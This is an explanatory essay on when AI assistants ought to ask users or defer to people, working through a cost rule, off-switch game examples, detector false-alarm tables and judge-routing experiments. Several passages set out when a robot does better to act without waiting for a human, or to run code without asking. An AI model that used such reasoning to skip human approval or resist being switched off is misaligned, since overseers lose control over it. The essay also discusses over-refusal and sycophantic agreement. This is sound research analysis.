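Statisticians have a standard rule for choices with a right answer, which *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970. If p is the chance that the assistant's choice is wrong, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of asking, the assistant should ask when

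p × L > c.

Suppose an assistant has to choose between two translations of a contract clause. The wrong one would take the user 50 minutes to correct, and answering a question would take 2 minutes, so the assistant should ask if its chance of error is above 4 percent. Posterior samples can give that chance if most annotators would recognise the right translation. After ten labels split six to four, 27 percent of samples favour the less popular translation, so the expected loss from choosing the more popular one is 13.5 minutes and the assistant should ask. After 100 labels with the same split, only 2.4 percent do, so the expected loss is 1.2 minutes and the assistant should decide for itself.

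This calculation assumes that the person always answers correctly. If they are wrong 25 percent of the time, asking reduces the chance of error only from 27 to 25 percent. That saves 1 minute on average, less than the question takes.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses similar reasoning to explain why a machine might let people overrule it. In the game, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the action is worth to them. Switching off is worth 0.

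For example, suppose the action is worth 6 with probability 0.7 and −4 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 3.0 on average (0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4). If the robot waits, a human who knows their own preferences will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 4.2 on average (0.7 × 6). The gain of 1.2 is the probability that the action is bad (0.3) times the loss it would cause (4). As long as the human never errs and waiting does no harm, the robot gains from waiting whenever it is unsure whether the action is good.

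The argument weakens once the human can make mistakes. If the human allows the good action only 77 percent of the time and the bad one 31 percent of the time, waiting is worth 2.86 and the robot does better to act. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The argument also needs the robot to be uncertain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that deferring to a fallible human is never the best choice for a robot without uncertainty.

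However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one achieves little. Making the robot more willing to wait reduced its usefulness more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. This is a warning for developers of ensembles, whose technical choices affect how much the members disagree.

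The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has a piece of code for deleting files. Only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern, and only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

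| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human's best policy is to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which is worth 1.75. So always deferring is not the best policy, even with a perfectly rational human.

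In this example, the human and the assistant could do even better by sharing what they know. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. So when an assistant asks a user to choose between two drafts, it has to explain how they differ for the question to be useful. A user who sees two summaries of a medical study cannot choose well if the assistant doesn't mention that one omits the side effects.

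### When the question is whose choice it is

The cost rule needs some modification when people have different preferences. With 10,000 labels split 60/40, the ensemble is almost certainly right about what the majority prefers, but a user from the same population has a 40 percent chance of preferring the other answer. The developer can keep the rule by counting an error whenever this user gets the answer they like less. If an error wastes 5 minutes of the user's time and a question takes 1, the expected loss from not asking is 2 minutes, so the assistant should ask.

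Changing the target in this way assumes that the choice belongs to the user. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) tests AI agents in regulated industries on cases where this is doubtful. An agent's safety training may favour protecting the public, while its instructions tell it to keep records internal and confidential. The company may want the agent to follow those instructions, while a regulator may want it to report wrongdoing. If the agent asks the company, it will learn what the company prefers, but not whether the company should decide.

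The rule fails altogether when one person finds two options incommensurable. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels typically have no "true label", because annotators may legitimately differ. One person's comparison may also lack a true label if several rankings are permissible. If we set p to 0 because neither option is a mistake, the assistant never asks. If we set p to 0.5 because half the ensemble members favour each option, it asks whenever an error would be more than twice as bad as a question. But the share of members favouring each option isn't a chance of error here, so neither calculation gives a reason to ask or not to ask.

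The argument from the off-switch game fails for the same reason. In that game, the robot waits because the human's decision reveals whether the action is good for the human. Sartre's student has no settled preference between enlisting and staying with his mother, so the assistant can't learn one by asking him. The best reason to leave the decision to him is that it is his life. Wang argues that a person who resolves such a choice by deliberating partly remakes himself, which would not happen if he tossed a coin. Wang also suggests that people may want to keep making some trade-offs between values themselves, even if machines become able to make them.

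An assistant that wrongly assumes a complete ranking may defer least when people have to choose between incomparable options. Benavoli and colleagues prove that people making such choices will look irrational to it, and in the off-switch game, signs of irrationality are a reason to defer less.

Arbitrary picking suits less important choices. Wang has no objection to a coin toss between Lisbon and Barcelona, and randomising is fast, easy and perhaps fairer. But a coin toss seems inappropriate for a decision like the student's.

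An AI agent that resolved the choice itself would have to deliberate and change its objectives until it preferred one option. Averaging the members' scores would also select an option, but Wang doesn't count this as resolving the choice, because it leaves the agent's objectives unchanged. No known technology lets AI agents revise their objectives as people do. Systems that modify their own reward models still follow procedures that people designed for human purposes. Agents with more freedom to change their objectives could drift from human goals and would be harder to interpret.

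Wang sees one possible advantage in this freedom. Randomising breaks the causal link between an agent's internal states and its choice, so if we ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, they would have to resolve those choices instead of randomising. Wang calls this a big "if" and leaves open whether to build such agents.

### Matching the response to the cause

Different causes of conflict call for different responses:

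| Situation | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | More labels or a better-informed judge | Asking a user who doesn't know the answer |
| Differences between people | Asking this user or offering alternatives | More labels from the same pool |
| One person's incomparability | Explaining the trade-off and returning the choice | A stronger judge |
| Shared error | Checking answers against outside evidence | Waiting for the members to conflict |

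An error that all the members share doesn't trigger deferral, because the members agree. The cost rule doesn't catch it either if the developer estimates p from the members' disagreement.

Offering alternatives gives the user something useful straight away, which asking does not. For the short story, the assistant could give balanced feedback and add that it can be blunter. But it shouldn't use what it knows about users to show them only the side they already favour. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that real conflicts of value should be visible. When a user makes a contested claim, the assistant should not hide the disagreement by agreeing with them. An assistant can make this mistake even if its answers across all users represent every view in the right proportions.

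### How many questions would be unnecessary

Suppose that 240 of 1,000 comparisons are truly divided, close to the share of diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2. Suppose also that a detector flags 60 percent of the divided comparisons and 30 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly divided | 144 | 96 | 240 |
| Not divided | 228 | 532 | 760 |
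| Total | 372 | 628 | 1,000 |

An assistant that defers on every flagged comparison asks 372 questions, of which only 144 (39 percent) concern a divided comparison. It also decides 96 divided comparisons without asking. If every question imposes the same burden and those about undivided comparisons have no benefit, the policy is worthwhile only if the benefit of a question about a divided comparison is at least 2.6 times the burden of asking it (372 / 144).

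A higher threshold leads to fewer unnecessary questions but more missed conflicts. If the detector's scores for divided and undivided comparisons follow normal distributions with equal spread, then when the false alarm rate is reduced to 10 percent, the detector catches only about 31 percent of conflicts. The assistant then asks about 150 questions, half of them useful, and misses 166 of the 240 divided comparisons.

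This imaginary detector is better than the real ones Zhang and colleagues tested. On the same assumption, their best model would catch only about half of the divided pairs at a 30 percent false alarm rate. Precision also falls quickly when the disagreements a developer wants to find are rarer. If a developer cared only about moral disagreements and these made up 10 of the 1,000 comparisons, the imaginary detector would flag 6 of them along with 297 other comparisons.

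False alarms may also follow a pattern. Afrin and Shihab warn that prompts with high disagreement may be those that elicit longer answers or answers cut off at the length limit. They propose comparing these prompts with others matched on length and average score. Without this comparison, a developer might believe that an assistant had learned to notice contested values when it had only learned to ask questions about long answers.

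### Risk and coverage

Researchers usually evaluate a system that can decline to answer with a risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides, and risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. To draw the curve, we rank all the cases by confidence and calculate the risk as the system decides more and more of them. Suppose there are ten comparisons, and the system is wrong on the sixth, ninth and tenth most confident:

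| Coverage | Wrong decisions | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by the area under this curve, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. In this example, the area is 0.096. It would be 0.065 if the three errors were the three least confident decisions, and 0.30 on average if confidence were unrelated to accuracy.

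A developer can also fix the acceptable error rate in advance. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) tests different thresholds on cases with known answers and calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate for each. It then chooses the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping this limit below the target. For example, if 10 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5 percent, but the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 8 percent. That threshold would meet a 10 percent target but not a 6 percent one.

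Both tools require a correct answer for every case, so they are unreliable guides to contested comparisons. Suppose people split 60/40 on a pair, and a system chooses the majority's answer. If the benchmark records the majority vote, the system is right, and deferring only reduces its coverage. If the benchmark records one random person's label, the system is wrong 40 percent of the time, and deferring will usually reduce its risk. Neither benchmark measures whether the user wanted to make the choice.

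### Experiments that pass on uncertain comparisons

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had inexpensive language models judge pairs of answers first and passed the uncertain cases to stronger models. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, their system guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement with people while judging almost 80 percent of the pairs. GPT-4 alone almost never reached that level of agreement.

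*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) improved the confidence estimates in such a system and aimed for 85 percent agreement. With one chain of three models, 93 percent of runs met the target on Chatbot Arena, but only 52 percent did on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The lower figure could be due to more frequent conflicts between values or to careless labelling.

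Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied the idea to training. They trained a model on about 6,800 human comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. It produces a margin and a separate measure of how far the pair lies from the training data. When the distance is above a threshold, the system asks DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and slower language model. As a baseline, the researchers sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on RewardBench was as follows:

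| Pairs sent to the judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The system gained most of the stronger judge's benefit while using it on fewer than half the pairs. On RM-Bench, a harder test of subtle errors and style bias, sending the judge 44 percent of pairs, chosen for their uncertainty, raised accuracy from 68.0 to 81.9 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for random pairs. The effect on a trained assistant was small. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, was 28.1 percent without the judge, 28.5 percent with random pairs and 29.8 percent with uncertain ones.

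The safety questions in RewardBench were an exception. When the system sent 42.5 percent of all pairs to the judge, accuracy on safety was 90.0 percent if it chose the pairs by uncertainty and 91.6 percent if it chose them at random. This may be because few of the most uncertain pairs concerned safety.

This method is poorly suited to finding conflicts of value. A margin near zero can mean that people's preferences are divided, and Xu and colleagues expect a stronger judge to be of little help there. They therefore use only the distance from the training data to decide when to consult the judge. If a type of question is common in the data and people have always disagreed about it, the system decides without the judge. When the judge declares a tie, the system records a 50/50 preference, but Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges tend to pick a winner even on contested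 pairs.

*AERO* (2026) uses an ensemble for a similar purpose. Each member votes for the candidate answer it scores highest, and the algorithm measures disagreement by the entropy of the votes. It then splits each batch of prompts in two, sending those with high disagreement to an oracle (a trusted source of labels) and using the ensemble to label those with low disagreement. If all the members overrate lists, they will agree that the answer with a list is better, and the assistant will learn from that label.

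Other methods ask a person about undecided cases, drop them or give them less weight. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) asks a human to compare two segments of behaviour when a reward ensemble's disagreement score, which is 0 when the members agree and 1 when they split evenly, passes a threshold. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains with several language-model judges and includes a mask that drops cases on which they disagree. Pan and colleagues give uncertain scores less weight. Dropping or discounting these cases may protect an assistant from bad scores, but it doesn't teach the assistant when to ask.

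The routing results of Xu and colleagues and the judging results of Jung and colleagues show that uncertainty can identify cases where a better judge will improve accuracy or agreement. Neither group tested whether users benefit when an assistant leaves a choice that depends on their values to them. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which gives an uncertain judge a second way to evaluate a case before it abstains, leaves subjective evaluation to future work. *ToolAlignBench* covers conflicts of value, but it measures how models resolve them. The simulations by Saravanan and colleagues come closer because asking the user was a possible response, but they involved no real users.

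### Too many questions

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that deferring to human judgment on every decision does not scale. The imaginary detector supports this objection. An assistant that used it while making 50 choices a day for someone would ask about 19 questions, and 11 of them would be unnecessary.

An assistant can ask fewer questions if one answer settles many comparisons. Since many disagreements are about length, it could ask once how much detail a user likes and remember the reply. It should still let the user change the setting, because somebody who wants short answers about recipes may want long ones about a diagnosis. For minor differences, the assistant can choose a draft and mention the alternative, which takes the user a few seconds to read. It can then reserve direct questions for choices that are important or hard to reverse.

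*The Specification Trap* also objects that a person's decision shows what they chose, not what they ought to have chosen. This matters little when someone decides how blunt feedback on their own story should be, but much more in the paper's example of content moderation, which has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. A moderator who settles each case personally still has to weigh those values, and the decisions affect other people.

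### Decisions that cannot wait

A self-driving car may face many hard choices on a single journey. Wang notes that handing all of them to the driver would defeat the purpose of automation and create serious safety hazards. In terms of the cost rule, asking can be more dangerous than choosing the slightly worse path. Wang expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses, and recommends concentrating on decisions that are less frequent and less urgent.

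People can sometimes make the hard choice in advance. In the liver study that Wang describes, policymakers choose the ranking rule beforehand, and the computer applies it automatically when an organ arrives, because a delay could damage the organ. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car could choose a more cautious or a faster driving style before setting off, within limits that protect other road users. This preserves some human control, although nobody can foresee every case the rule will decide.

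### Refusals that take a side

Declining to answer can favour one view. If an assistant declined to answer the question about physically disciplining a pet, the user would get no list of methods. That result is much closer to the reply that no method is acceptable than to the reply that listed some. Asking what behaviour the user wants to correct, or explaining why people disagree about physical discipline, would be less one-sided.

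The choice of ensemble members can also introduce a slant. If all the members are trained on one community's labels, their rankings will conflict on questions that divide that community but agree on questions where it differs from other communities. The assistant would then present only the community's internal disputes as open, and answer the other questions as if they were settled.

A pattern of deferral can also be biased even if each case looks reasonable. An assistant might write the argument for a policy whenever asked, but respond to requests for the opposing argument by saying that the user should judge. *VAL-Bench* (2025) uses paired questions about controversial issues, and its annotators mark whether the two responses agree, disagree or refuse to take a position. A developer could use similar pairs to compare how often an assistant defers on each side of an issue.
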